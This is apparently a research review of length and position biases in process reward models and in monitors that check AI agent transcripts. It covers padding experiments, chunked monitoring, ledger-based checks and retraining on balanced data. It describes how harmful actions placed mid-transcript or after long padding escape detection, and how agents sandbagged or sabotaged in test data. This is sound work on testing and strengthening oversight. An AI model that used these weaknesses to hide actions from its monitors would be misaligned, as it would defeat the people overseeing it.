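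P(c, ℓ) − P(c*, ℓ)

which is the effect of correctness at the step's actual length. Suppose a long, correct step scores 0.80. A step of the same length with no sign of being right or wrong would score 0.35, and a short step of that kind 0.25. Length then contributes 0.10 and correctness 0.45.

Length bias can only be estimated, because nobody can write a step that has length but no content to judge. The lengthening experiment measures how a real step's score changes when it is lengthened but its correctness stays fixed. This change equals the length bias only if length adds the same amount to the scores of right and wrong steps. If length raised only the scores of correct steps, it would do a monitor little harm.

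### Three corrections

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the PRM's score r:

r − αℓ

The main results use an α of 0.0001, so 200 extra units of length cost a step 0.02.

The second correction is a bias estimator, a small language model whose output b should depend on a step's length but not its meaning. To hide the meaning, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues scramble the estimator's input. A language model receives each token as a number, its place in a vocabulary list, and the scrambling randomly shifts each number by up to about five. This keeps the step's length but mostly turns its text into nonsense. Without the scrambling, the full method's accuracy on MATH-500 was 2 points lower, which they attribute to the estimator learning about the content too.

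The third correction is to train the PRM and the estimator together. During training, the combined score is r × σ(b), where σ squeezes b into the range from 0 to 1. Both models learn to make this product match the correctness labels, which gives a shared loss, L. Each model also has a term of its own, based on the correlation between its output and step length (ρ_r for the PRM and ρ_b for the estimator):

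- PRM: L + λ_r ρ_r²
- Estimator: L − λ_b ρ_b²

Training minimizes these losses, so it pushes the PRM away from any correlation with length and the estimator towards one. The corrected score then subtracts the part attributed to length:

r × σ(b) − c × σ(b) − αℓ

Here c sets the strength of the correction, and a value of about 1.1 generally worked well.

Like regressing out length, the term ρ_r² can remove real evidence of error. If wrong steps in the training data are longer on average, the term penalizes even a perfect PRM. Removing the correlation separately among correct and incorrect steps avoids this problem, and this is the aim when the estimator is trained alone with the PRM fixed.

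### Choosing among sixteen solutions

The main test was best-of-16 selection. For each problem, a PRM trained on PRM800K chose among eight solutions by Llama-3-70B and a lengthened version of each. The problems came from MATH-500 and from GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. "Length" in the table is the average length of the selected solutions.

| Corrections | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
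|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 555.7 | 71.0% | 324.6 |
| Penalty | 43.2% | 495.1 | 71.5% | 300.1 |
| Estimator | 44.8% | 525.0 | 71.5% | 303.6 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370.4 | 72.1% | 258.6 |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2% | 494.9 | 73.2% | 237.4 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313.2 | 73.8% | 202.5 |

The 43.2% may be a misprint, because the average in the same row is consistent with 44.8%. With either figure, the penalty alone did not improve accuracy on MATH-500. Even in the full method, a much stronger penalty (α = 0.1) cut accuracy to 38.8%.

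The drop in selected length (44% on MATH-500) is less impressive than it looks, because the pool also contains a version of every solution that repeats its content and is twice as long. A PRM that switched from always choosing the repeated version to always choosing the original would halve the selected length without choosing a different solution.

Even a tiny penalty can cause this switch when a PRM has little length bias, because the PRM gives the two versions of the step almost equal scores. When Zheng, Zhu and colleagues added the penalty to the estimator and joint training, the selected responses on MATH-500 became 37% shorter, but accuracy rose by only 1 point.

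Switching between twins can't explain the gain in accuracy, because both twins should reach the same answer. But the lengthened copies may have made the uncorrected PRM less accurate than it would be on an ordinary pool, by raising some solutions' scores more than others' and so changing the ranking. Repeating the comparison on the eight original solutions alone would show how much of the gain remains.

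The accuracy gains are also uneven. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues added the estimator and penalty to three existing PRMs and used them to choose among solutions from two smaller models, MetaMath-Mistral-7B and MuggleMath-13B. The selected solutions were shorter in all 12 comparisons, while accuracy rose in six, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Only two of the gains were statistically significant, both for Qwen's PRM on MATH-500.

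With all three corrections, accuracy on MuggleMath's solutions rose by 1.0 point on MATH-500 and 1.2 points on GSM-Plus. The published gain for MetaMath on MATH-500 is 6.8 points, but its uncorrected accuracy and length (30.4% and 411.1) are identical to MuggleMath's, so one pair of figures was probably copied by mistake.

ProcessBench tests PRMs without artificial copies. The PRM with all three corrections averaged 60.9 on the benchmark's combined score for faulty and correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained on the same human labels, averaged 56.5. Other training differences could account for some of this gap, but the corrections evidently did not make the PRM worse at finding errors.

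### A longer wording is also a different wording

Researchers had already studied length bias in reward models that score whole answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that these models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful the answers are. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), scores tended to rise with length even for models trained to have no length bias, with rank correlations between score and length of 0.27 to 0.47.

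Some of the reported bias may come from the way researchers measured it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model asked to change one attribute of an answer changes others as well. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute it was asked to change. If a reward model prefers text without typos, comparing its scores for the original and the rewrite mistakes that preference for an effect of the intended change.

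Their remedy is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of length on a short answer, an experimenter would have the language model lengthen it, then have the model shorten the result, and compare the two rewrites:

R(lengthened) − R(lengthened, then shortened)

Both texts now have their typos corrected, so the effect of the corrections cancels out. This works if the unintended changes are the same on average in both directions and affect the score equally in long and short answers.

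The same concern applies to DeepSeek's rewrites in the CoLD experiment. A longer wording might explain the step better and so partly deserve a higher score. Repeating the text avoids this problem because it adds no explanation, and a reader might even mark the step down for the repetition. A higher score for a step with repeated text is therefore better evidence of length bias than a higher score for a reworded one.

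### Later tests on PRMs

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that wordiness had almost no effect on scores. They had GPT-4o rewrite ProcessBench solutions in wordier or terser language and discarded rewrites that changed the meaning. The wordier versions lowered the score by an average of 0.01 with Qwen's PRM and 0.03 with Skywork's, while the terser versions lowered it by 0.01 and 0.04. When the two sets of rewrites are compared with each other, in the spirit of RATE, the wordier versions score the same as the terser ones with Qwen's PRM and 0.01 higher with Skywork's.

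This seems to conflict with the CoLD results, where Qwen's PRM was among those that selected much shorter solutions once corrected. But selection can depend on very small differences. If two twins have the highest scores in a pool, a gap of 0.001 decides which one the PRM picks, but it would hardly ever change the verdict of a monitor with a fixed cut-off. Tiwari and colleagues also tested only reworded text, so a PRM could pass their test and still favor repeated steps.

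Adding whole steps has a larger effect on some PRMs. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, inserted steps that restate earlier ones and scored each solution by the average of its step scores. If k original steps average r̄ and m restatements average r̄_new, the solution's score changes by

m/(k + m) × (r̄_new − r̄)

Restatements therefore raise a solution's average score whenever they score above that average. Five restatements scoring 0.95 each would raise the kettle run's average from 0.72 to 0.84, although the $40 refund would still score 0.10.

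The solution's score rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases with Qwen's PRM, 22.4% with Math-Shepherd and 1.9% with a PRM called RLHFlow, though Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly. A score capped at 1 can rise by more than 10% only if it starts below about 0.91. Since Shihab and colleagues had planted errors in half of the solutions, many of the solutions whose scores rose this much may have been faulty.

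This effect comes from the number of steps and the rule for combining their scores, so it doesn't replicate the CoLD finding. It does show that a PRM can be steady when steps get wordier but still easily influenced by additional steps, as Qwen's was.

### From mathematics to agent runs

These experiments all use mathematical solutions, in which the model writes every word of a step. In an agent run, a step may also include a tool's output, so it may be long only because the agent opened a large file. A PRM that gives wordy algebra higher scores may not do the same for such steps.

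A prompted judge's errors can depend on the kind of step, which makes any correlation between errors and length in unaltered solutions hard to interpret. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels on steps from PRM800K. The judge was too strict, especially on computations, where its acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points below the human rate. It was also stricter on later steps. If computations differ in average length from other steps, the judge's errors would vary with length even if length had no effect on its verdicts.

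For agents, the closest evidence concerns the length of the run. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) had a language model judge 500 coding runs at every tenth step and treated its scores as probabilities of success. The average rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100. Accurate forecasts for individual runs should change as the work proceeds, but their average should stay the same because the share of these runs that eventually succeed is fixed. The judge's forecasts also became much less accurate. The paper calls this a strong length bias, though the judge may have been responding to signs of progress, which also accumulate during a run.

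If step-length bias carries over to agents, it could add to the effect of the any-step rule. Under that rule, writing the same work as a few wordy steps gives the monitor fewer chances to flag the run, and a PRM with this bias would also score each step more leniently. Training an agent to avoid flags from such a monitor would then reward long steps for both reasons.

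## Moving the same action to another place in the transcript

An experimenter can move an action without rewriting it by padding the transcript, which means adding harmless activity before or after a fixed passage. Padding also lengthens the whole run, so it can't change the action's position alone.

| Change | Step number | Distance from the end | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad before the action | Rises | Same | Rises |
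| Pad after the action | Same | Rises | Rises |
| Move the action within a run of fixed length | Changes | Changes | Same |

An experimenter who uses all three designs can still partly separate the effects. If detection falls with padding on either side of the action but stays level when the action moves within a transcript of fixed length, length must be the cause.

The test also needs a benign twin, a copy of the transcript that differs only in lacking the bad step. Suppose a monitor gives the faulty kettle run a suspicion score of 80 and a twin with the correct $36 refund a score of 20. The experimenter then adds the same padding to both. If the scores become 60 and 0, the monitor gives longer runs lower scores but separates the two as well as before, which is a length shortcut. If both scores become 50, the monitor can no longer distinguish the runs, which is lost sensitivity. The faulty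 run's score falls in both cases, so the experimenter needs the twin's score to tell a length shortcut from lost sensitivity.

### Up to 800,000 tokens of harmless activity

Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, padded coding-agent transcripts and gave them to three frontier models from early 2026: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They note that real coding transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely exceed 100,000.

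They built two kinds of test. For the first, they took transcripts from the MonitorBench collection that contained a harmful action and joined them with clean transcripts of ordinary coding sessions. For the second, they added one short, obviously harmful passage to a clean transcript.

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded the MonitorBench actions, the models missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The range is so wide partly because the ratio depends on the original miss rate. For example, an increase from 1% to 30% and an increase from 30% to 60% both add about 30 percentage points, but the ratios are 30 and 2.

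Each model had to answer true or false. Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate precisely. They therefore trust comparisons of one model across lengths more than comparisons between models.

A false-alarm rate that stays below 2% could still hide a shift in the monitor's threshold. Suppose the suspicion scores of bad and clean runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and flags 1.5% of clean ones. If padding only raised the monitor's effective threshold, so that it caught 70% of bad runs, its false-alarm rate would drop to about 0.05%. Both rates are under 2%, and telling them apart takes hundreds of long clean transcripts. With a 1.5% rate, a set of 200 would still contain no false alarms about one time in twenty.

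The padding clearly changed the verdicts, but the result is not clear evidence of either a shortcut or lost sensitivity. It does count against a shortcut in which monitors treat longer transcripts as more suspicious, because these monitors caught fewer of the harmful actions after padding, and that shortcut would have led them to catch more.

Lost sensitivity is also plausible because language models get worse at ordinary tasks as their input grows. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) kept the tasks simple and varied only the input length, and accuracy still fell. Their employer, Chroma, sells a database for retrieving short passages, so it has an interest in this finding. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), an agent auditing code passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context and 3 of 10 with about 299,000 characters of relevant context. With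 so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

### Detection is worst in the middle

Martin and Roger also moved the short harmful passage to different points in a long transcript. The models detected it least often in the middle, and the effect was stronger without extended reasoning. When Martin and Roger padded MonitorBench transcripts with 500,000 tokens before and 100,000 after, detection fell to 5% for a model answering without extended reasoning. Detection by Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but much less.

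A dip in detection in the middle of the transcript is hard to explain by a simple position shortcut. Detection would be worst at the start if suspicion rose steadily with the step number, and worst at the end if it fell.

The models recognized the short passages when the transcript ended right after them. Ending it there doesn't change the step number or the earlier activity, so those alone can't explain the misses. The later activity must also contribute, either by separating the passage from the verdict or by making the transcript longer. For the subtler MonitorBench actions, however, padding before the action was enough to lower detection.

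Trained guard models, which label a single prompt or response as safe or unsafe, show a different pattern. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) placed the same harmful cue at different points in a prompt and added growing amounts of filler. Several guards did much worse when the cue came early in a longer prompt. Lek and colleagues attribute this to the guards' left-to-right design, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Their own guard, which reads in both directions, stayed close to its best score wherever the cue was, but its different training objective could account for part of the difference.

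F1 falls both when a guard misses more and when more of its flags are false, so the F1 result shows that these guards depend on position but doesn't show whether the cause is a shortcut or lost sensitivity. Prompts are also much simpler than agent runs, where a step may be wrong only because of something that happened many steps earlier.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that, on unpadded runs, judges often failed to penalize even a violation in the final turn when it followed a series of successful, harmless turns. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. But longer runs in this benchmark also differ in content, so unlike the padding experiments, these results can't isolate the effect of length.

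### More reasoning, reminders and repeated checks

More reasoning usually helped Martin and Roger's monitors. However, Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning budget when given one, and a larger budget did not help GPT-5.4 on MonitorBench transcripts with padding added at the start.

The researchers also reminded the monitor after every tool call to look for harmful actions. This improved detection of the obvious passages but not of the MonitorBench actions with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. A reminder adds no information about the run, so the improvement suggests that the monitor could already recognize the obvious passages. The reminders may also have made the monitor more likely to flag anything, and checking this would require measuring the false-alarm rate on clean transcripts with the same reminders. Fine-tuning a monitor helped mainly on test cases that resembled the training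 data.

Repeated checks worked better when they were more frequent. In this setup, the monitor reads the transcript up to a certain action, gives a verdict, and later starts over from the beginning with a longer portion. With frequent checks, one comes soon after the harmful action, before much other activity follows.

This can take a lot of compute, because the monitor rereads the whole transcript so far at each check. For an 800,000-token run with 400 steps of equal length, checking after every step means reading about 160 million tokens, 200 times as many as in a single pass. Checking after every twentieth step reduces this to 8.4 million, about ten times as many as in a single pass.

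Repeated checks give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, as the any-step rule does, so an operator has to measure false alarms for the whole schedule of checks.

### Reading the transcript in chunks

Chunking avoids the rereading by splitting the transcript into short pieces that the monitor judges separately. A small experiment tested this on 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the evaluation organization METR. The agent behaved normally in 293 transcripts. In the other 260, it gave up or deliberately underperformed, usually because its prompt had told it to. The experimenters removed that prompt before showing the transcripts to the monitor, GPT-4.1 mini.

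The monitor scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, where the highest chunk score became the score for the run. Both methods used a cut-off of 50. In runs where the agent deliberately solved only part of the problem, chunking caught about 93% of the cases that the whole-transcript monitor had missed. It caught about 86% of the missed cases in which the agent pretended to be a weaker model and 45% of the missed refusals, but it improved little on sabotage. Neither method caught any of the 70 transcripts in two other categories.

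The chunked monitor caught more runs without raising more false alarms. All its errors were misses, so it flagged none of the 293 normal transcripts, even though taking the highest of many scores normally raises the false-alarm rate, as the any-step rule does. With a lower cut-off, the whole-transcript monitor might have caught some of the same runs, but probably not many, because the scores tended to be close to 0 or 100.

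Despite this gain, the experiment doesn't show a length shortcut or a loss of sensitivity in longer transcripts. If transcript length had caused the misses, chunking should have helped much less on short transcripts, but it helped on short and long ones alike. Both monitors caught a larger share of refusals in longer transcripts. Chunking also changes how often the monitor answers the question and how much text each answer covers, and either change could explain the improvement.

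In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.1 mini retrieved a planted fact from any position in a context of up to a million tokens. Retrieving a fact on request is evidently easier than judging from a long transcript whether an agent was deliberately underperforming.

Chunking can separate pieces of evidence that a monitor has to see together. If the returns policy is in one chunk of the kettle run and the refund is in the next, a monitor that sees only the second chunk can't detect that $40 is too much. *StepShield* (2026) tested a judge with different amounts of history on runs of 3 to 20 steps. The judge caught 58% of the bad runs with only the current step, 60% with three earlier steps, 62% with five and 60% with all of them. *StepShield* attributes the final dip to irrelevant early steps, but a two-point difference is weak evidence for that.

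### The suspicion gap

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AutoMonitor-Bench, did use benign twins in *Paranoid Monitors*. They started with simulated runs in which an agent reads a user's emails and makes payments. They then inserted email and file searches to produce runs in six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They put the bad step at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 runs for each combination of length and position.

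There were four kinds of violation, and each demanded something different of the monitor:

- finding one relevant fact elsewhere in the transcript
- working out which person a role refers to
- adding up evidence scattered over several steps
- checking an action against a restriction set by the user

The monitor gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The suspicion gap is the mean score of the bad runs minus the mean score of their benign twins:

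Δ = μ_bad − μ_benign

Mohammadi uses the same idea for yes-or-no verdicts. This measure, which Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean counterparts flagged.

Yang and colleagues tested seven models from the Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families. Given a general instruction to look for suspicious behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated bad runs from benign ones reasonably well in short transcripts, but barely separated them above 50,000 tokens. The separation fell most sharply for violations that required finding one fact or adding up scattered evidence. For the other two kinds of violation, it was small at every length.

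Yang and colleagues call the failure paranoia, meaning that monitors become suspicious of harmless activity in long runs. They prefer the gap to AUROC because they consider AUROC less sensitive to such shifts. But the gap also misses a shift that affects all runs equally. If extra length added one point to every score, the mean scores for bad and benign runs would both rise by one and the gap would stay the same. A gap near zero means that the monitor gives bad and benign runs nearly the same average score, which could be high or low.

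The collapse is therefore better evidence of lost sensitivity than of a length shortcut. A shortcut alone could produce the collapse only by pushing nearly all scores to one end of the scale, so that bad and benign runs both got a 5 or both got a 1. The monitors may well have had a shortcut too, but showing this would require checking whether scores for benign runs rose across the length bands.

Padding changed the kind of activity in the runs as well as their length. In the longest band, inserted activity made up 53% to 58% of the tokens for three of the four kinds of violation, and the mix of tools was very different from the original runs. The benign twins had the same padding, so this doesn't bias the comparison within a band. But a monitor may have done worse in the longest band because of the unrelated searches rather than the number of tokens.

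The fourth kind, with scattered evidence, is a useful check because its tool mix hardly changed. Inserted activity made up only 6% of the tokens in the longest band, yet the gap collapsed there too, which suggests that the tool mix isn't the whole explanation. But some models often refused to judge these runs, apparently mistaking the request for one to help with financial crime. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 80% to 100% of them in every length band.

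Yang and colleagues placed the bad step at three positions but report their results by length, not by position. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether detection is worst in the middle of the transcript.

### The ledger method

To restore the gap, Yang and colleagues split the monitor's work into two stages. One model reads the whole transcript and writes a short ledger of the facts relevant to one kind of violation. Another model then reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. For the kettle run, the ledger might record the price, the restocking fee and the amount refunded.

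With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 in the longest band for most kinds of violation. All seven models improved at checking restrictions. The weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex kinds of violation. When the evidence was scattered, the ledger's neutral wording sometimes caused the second model to miss the violation.

A gap of 1.5 can still occur with many errors. The second model's instructions assign a score of 1 to a "pass" in the ledger and a score of 4 or 5 to a clear "fail". If every pass scored 1 and every fail scored 4, the gap would be three times the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A gap of 1.5 would then mean that the two rates differ by 50 percentage points, for example with 60% of bad runs and 10% of benign ones flagged.

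The comparison also changes the prompts, not just the number of stages. The first-stage prompts specify what to check, such as whether an action respected the user's restriction, and three of the four ask for a pass or fail. The general monitor has to identify possible problems without being given a specific check. Its prompt also states that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious, which could make it less likely to report some of the violations.

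Telling a judge what to check can make a large difference by itself. Mohammadi showed one judge all the steps of each run and varied only the instruction. On faults that left the final reply unchanged, the judge had a paired discrimination of 0.69 when asked only about the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a similar effect in short sessions where an assistant looks up a customer's personal details. In some sessions the assistant gave another customer's value, which was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as an address. Seven models averaged 58.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad sessions blocked and the share of good ones approved). A short instruction to check the value's type raised this to 83.8%.

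The ledger's success therefore doesn't show that splitting the work restored sensitivity. Testing a single-stage monitor with the same named check on the same long runs would show how much the second stage adds. But the result suggests that much of the lost sensitivity is recoverable, because the first stage reads the full transcript and can still find the relevant facts.

### Sessions of 2 to 64 turns

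Xu also varied the length of the sessions, this time using values of the right type. A monitor given only one such session cannot determine whose value the assistant gave. Xu therefore ran each request again after changing only the other customers' data, and gave the monitor both runs and a rule to block the session if the two values differed.

The sessions ranged from 2 to 64 turns, with the value always in the middle and unrelated work around it. When the monitors were given only one run, their balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Chance accuracy is the correct result here because there was nothing to find, and it indicates that the surrounding turns did not reveal the answer.

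With both runs and the rule, average balanced accuracy declined smoothly as sessions grew longer, but no individual model showed that pattern. Five of the seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points. Both were near-perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and Xu found nothing in their short-session scores that predicted the drop.

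Those two monitors could be using a length shortcut or losing sensitivity in long sessions. A monitor whose shortcut was to approve every long session would score 50% on them, and so would one that compared the values correctly in short sessions but guessed in long ones. Reporting the share of bad sessions blocked separately from the share of good sessions approved would distinguish the two.

The sweep shows no sign of either problem in the other five monitors on this task. The task is easier than most monitoring because the rule specifies exactly which two values to compare. The design also keeps the value at the midpoint, so its step number grows with session length and the experiment can't separate their effects.

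### A cue that two judges missed

An experiment that controls length and position can still contain another cue, as Xu discovered in an earlier version of this benchmark. That version covered 40 kinds of personal detail, each with one handwritten pair of values, one belonging to the customer and the other to another customer. The test assumed that nobody could tell from one session whose value the assistant had given. Two frontier language models reviewed all 40 pairs and found no problems.

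Xu then compared the values within each pair. In 28 pairs, the values could be ordered, for example by amount or date. The other customer's value was larger, higher or later in 25 of those 28.

A sign test gives the probability of such an uneven split if a coin toss had decided each pair. There are 2^28 possible sequences of tosses, and 3,683 of them have at least 25 heads. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction, the probability is

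2 × 3,683 / 2^28 ≈ 0.000027

or about 1 in 36,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating high values as leaks, without checking whose they were.

Xu repaired the benchmark by giving each kind of detail four interchangeable values. The program draws two of them at random and assigns either one to the customer with equal probability, so the value shown in a session carries no information about whether it is a leak.

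Three of Xu's earlier findings did not hold after the repair. Monitors that knew the customer's true value but had no comparison rule had seemed to reach 90% accuracy, but now averaged 68.2%. One model that had scored 50% under every method now reached 79%. Reasoning had seemed to make monitors worse, but this effect reversed.

Padded transcripts can also contain cues of this kind. For two of their four kinds of violation, Yang and colleagues made the benign twin by removing the block that contained the bad step. Unless something else fills the space, the bad run is longer than its twin in every such pair, and a sign test on length would give the most extreme result possible. This probably does little harm when a monitor scores one run at a time, because runs within a band differ in length for many other reasons. It would invalidate a test in which the monitor sees both twins and has to pick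 the bad one, because always picking the longer run would score 100%.

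## Retraining on data balanced by position and length

Padding can show that a trained monitor's verdicts depend on position, but not why. One possible cause is a link between position and label in the training data. An experimenter can test this by retraining the monitor on data in which position doesn't help predict the label. If the new monitor flags more early steps and fewer late ones than the original did, the original probably relied on that link.

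Any retraining changes some verdicts, and balancing often means training on less data. The comparison therefore needs a control monitor, retrained on the same amount of data with the link between position and label left in. If balanced retraining doesn't change the verdicts, the monitor may never have used position, or it may have learned to use position in earlier training and the new data didn't undo this.

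*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this design for other shortcuts, fine-tuning models on datasets in which the shortcut ranges from useless to perfectly reliable. In one task, a model judges mathematical solutions that come with an opinion. At a shortcut strength of 0.95, an incorrect opinion accompanies 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. The equivalent for a monitor would be a series of training sets in which errors fall progressively later. If the monitor learns the link between position and error, its bias towards late steps should grow along the series.

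### Weighting the steps

The simplest way to break the link is to keep every training step but change how much each one counts. A step at position t with label y gets the weight

w(t, y) = P(t) P(y) / P(t, y)

The denominator is the share of training steps that have this position and label. The numerator is what the share would be if position and label were unrelated. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for shortcuts such as the background of a photograph.

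A dataset of 1,000 early steps and 1,000 late steps has 20 bad early steps and 200 bad late ones, at the rates from the earlier example of a correct base rate that leads to wrong verdicts. Half of all steps are early, 11% are bad, and 1% are both, so an early bad step gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.11 / 0.01 = 5.5.

| Steps | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, bad | 20 | 5.50 | 110 |
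| Early, good | 980 | 0.91 | 890 |
| Late, bad | 200 | 0.55 | 110 |
| Late, good | 800 | 1.11 | 890 |

Early and late steps are now both 11% bad, so the position no longer helps to predict the label. But half the weight on bad steps rests on just 20 examples, which makes training noisier. If individual examples vary equally, a weighted average is as precise as a plain average of

(Σw)² / Σw²

examples. For the bad steps this is 220² / (20 × 5.5² + 200 × 0.55²), or about 73, so the 220 bad steps carry the information of 73. With only 2 bad early steps instead of 20, the 202 bad steps would carry the information of 8.

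Makar and colleagues also find that weighting alone gives noisy results. They add a penalty that pushes the network to represent the two groups (here, early and late steps) the same way. The penalty must also be weighted, because otherwise it can remove real evidence about the label, as CoLD's correlation penalty can.

Their method makes two assumptions that monitor data can violate. The first is that every combination of position and label occurs. When annotators cut each record at the first mistake, a wrong step is always the last one, and reweighting cannot create examples of wrong steps followed by other steps. The second is that neither the label nor the shortcut causes the other. Failure can lengthen a run, so weighting by length would discard some real evidence, as would regressing length out.

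The same formula can balance position and length together if t stands for a combination of the two. However, with ten bands of position and five of length, the 220 bad steps would average only about four per combination. "Position" also needs a precise definition, because balancing by step number across runs of different lengths can leave a link between the label and the distance from the end.

### Dropping, repeating and planting errors

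A developer can change which steps are in the training set instead of weighting them. The table shows four ways to do this with the same 2,000 steps. Each makes bad steps about as common early in a trajectory as late.

| Change | Bad early steps | Bad late steps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop late bad steps | 20 of 1,000 | 16 of 816 | Loses 184 bad steps |
| Drop early good steps | 20 of 100 | 200 of 1,000 | Loses 900 good steps |
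| Repeat early bad steps | 245 of 1,225 | 200 of 1,000 | Adds no new errors |
| Plant 180 early errors | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | Planted errors may be recognizable |

Only planting errors early in trajectories gives the monitor new examples of early errors to learn from. Repeating the 20 real ones about twelve times each may lead it to memorize them.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to plant an error at a chosen step of a symbolic argument. The method keeps everything before that step, corrupts the step, and recomputes the rest from the corrupted result. For most kinds of error, it discards the example if the corrupted conclusion follows from the earlier steps. The kind of error depends on the rule of inference used at the chosen step, so if some rules occur mainly late in arguments, the kinds of error will still vary with position.

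For agents, *AgenTracer* (2025) creates part of its training data by planting errors in successful runs, so the location of each error is known. However, planted errors can carry their own cues. Xu and Gao's fine-tuned models relied heavily on one such cue, the point where the agent's written reasoning stopped. If every planted error has such a cue, spreading the errors evenly over the run replaces the position shortcut with a different one.

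### A controlled test in document search

The clearest experiment on balancing concerns dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank the documents by their similarity to the query. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight language models separately on four training sets. The sets differed in where the relevant passage appeared in the documents: always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in each position. Each set had about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths.

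Every model came to favor the position emphasized in its training data. For example, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.67 on passages at the very start of a document after training on early passages, and 0.42 after training on late ones. For passages far into a document, the scores were 0.41 and 0.70. (The score measures ranking quality, and 1 is perfect.)

Yu and colleagues measure position bias by dividing a model's lowest score at any position by its highest and subtracting the result from 1, so 0 means no difference between positions. Balanced training lowered this figure by 56% to 87% compared with the most biased of the three skewed versions of each model. Compared with the least biased version, the reduction on their main benchmark was 39% to 76%. Some dependence on position remained in every model.

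Balancing barely lowered average ranking quality on the tests designed to vary position. On the main test, the balanced version was the best of the four for five of the eight models and at most 0.007 behind the best for the other three. The larger drawback was that balancing left out more than 90% of the examples from each training set, because every group had to be cut to the size of the rarest combination of position and length, which had only 8,189 of the 481,236 usable examples.

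This is strong evidence that fine-tuning data can create a position bias and that balanced data can reduce it. But a retriever only has to find a relevant passage, while a monitor has to judge whether an action was wrong given everything that came before.

### Balanced error positions in an agent monitor

No known study trains the same agent monitor on skewed and on balanced error positions and compares the results. In the closest study, *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) planted errors at random steps in math runs by two multi-agent systems, DyLAN and MacNet, and kept the runs that failed. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 4,000 of these runs, with equal numbers of errors in each part of the run.

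The equal split is useful because planting errors at random isn't enough to balance them. An agent has more time to repair an early error than a late one, so keeping only failed runs probably leaves too many late errors.

Fine-tuning raised the model's AUROC for picking out the faulty step from 0.505 to 0.762. Without a comparison model trained on data with skewed positions, it is unclear how much of the gain came from balancing.

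Feng and colleagues also tested the model on runs whose errors were mostly early, in the middle or late. Using the model's scores, they excluded as many steps as they could while keeping the faulty step in 80% of the runs. The more steps they could exclude, the better the model had located the error.

| Where most errors were | Steps excluded, DyLAN | Steps excluded, MacNet |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 78% | 82% |
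| Middle | 66% | 75% |
| Late | 34% | 63% |

Even after training on balanced data, the model located early errors much better than late ones. Training on this data didn't reward favoring early steps, so late errors may be harder to recognize, for instance because fewer consequences follow them. Balancing the data can't make errors equally easy to find at every position.

### Comparing two steps at the same point

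Agrawal and colleagues' training method, PRISM, avoids the link in another way. Most PRMs learn to label one step at a time. PRISM gives the model a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial solution, and trains it to score the correct one higher. If the two scores are r_good and r_bad, the loss is

−log σ(r_good − r_bad)

where σ is the same function as in CoLD. Both steps have the same step number, so the number can't help the model to tell them apart.

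But this loss doesn't remove the PRM's existing position bias. Suppose the correct option scores 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.6 at step 3, while at step 30 they score 0.6 and 0.3. The difference is 0.3 at both steps, so the loss is the same and gives no incentive to remove the downward drift. A monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 would pass the incorrect option at step 3 but flag the one at step 30. PRISM is therefore better suited to its main purpose, choosing between possible next steps, than to monitoring with one fixed cut-off.

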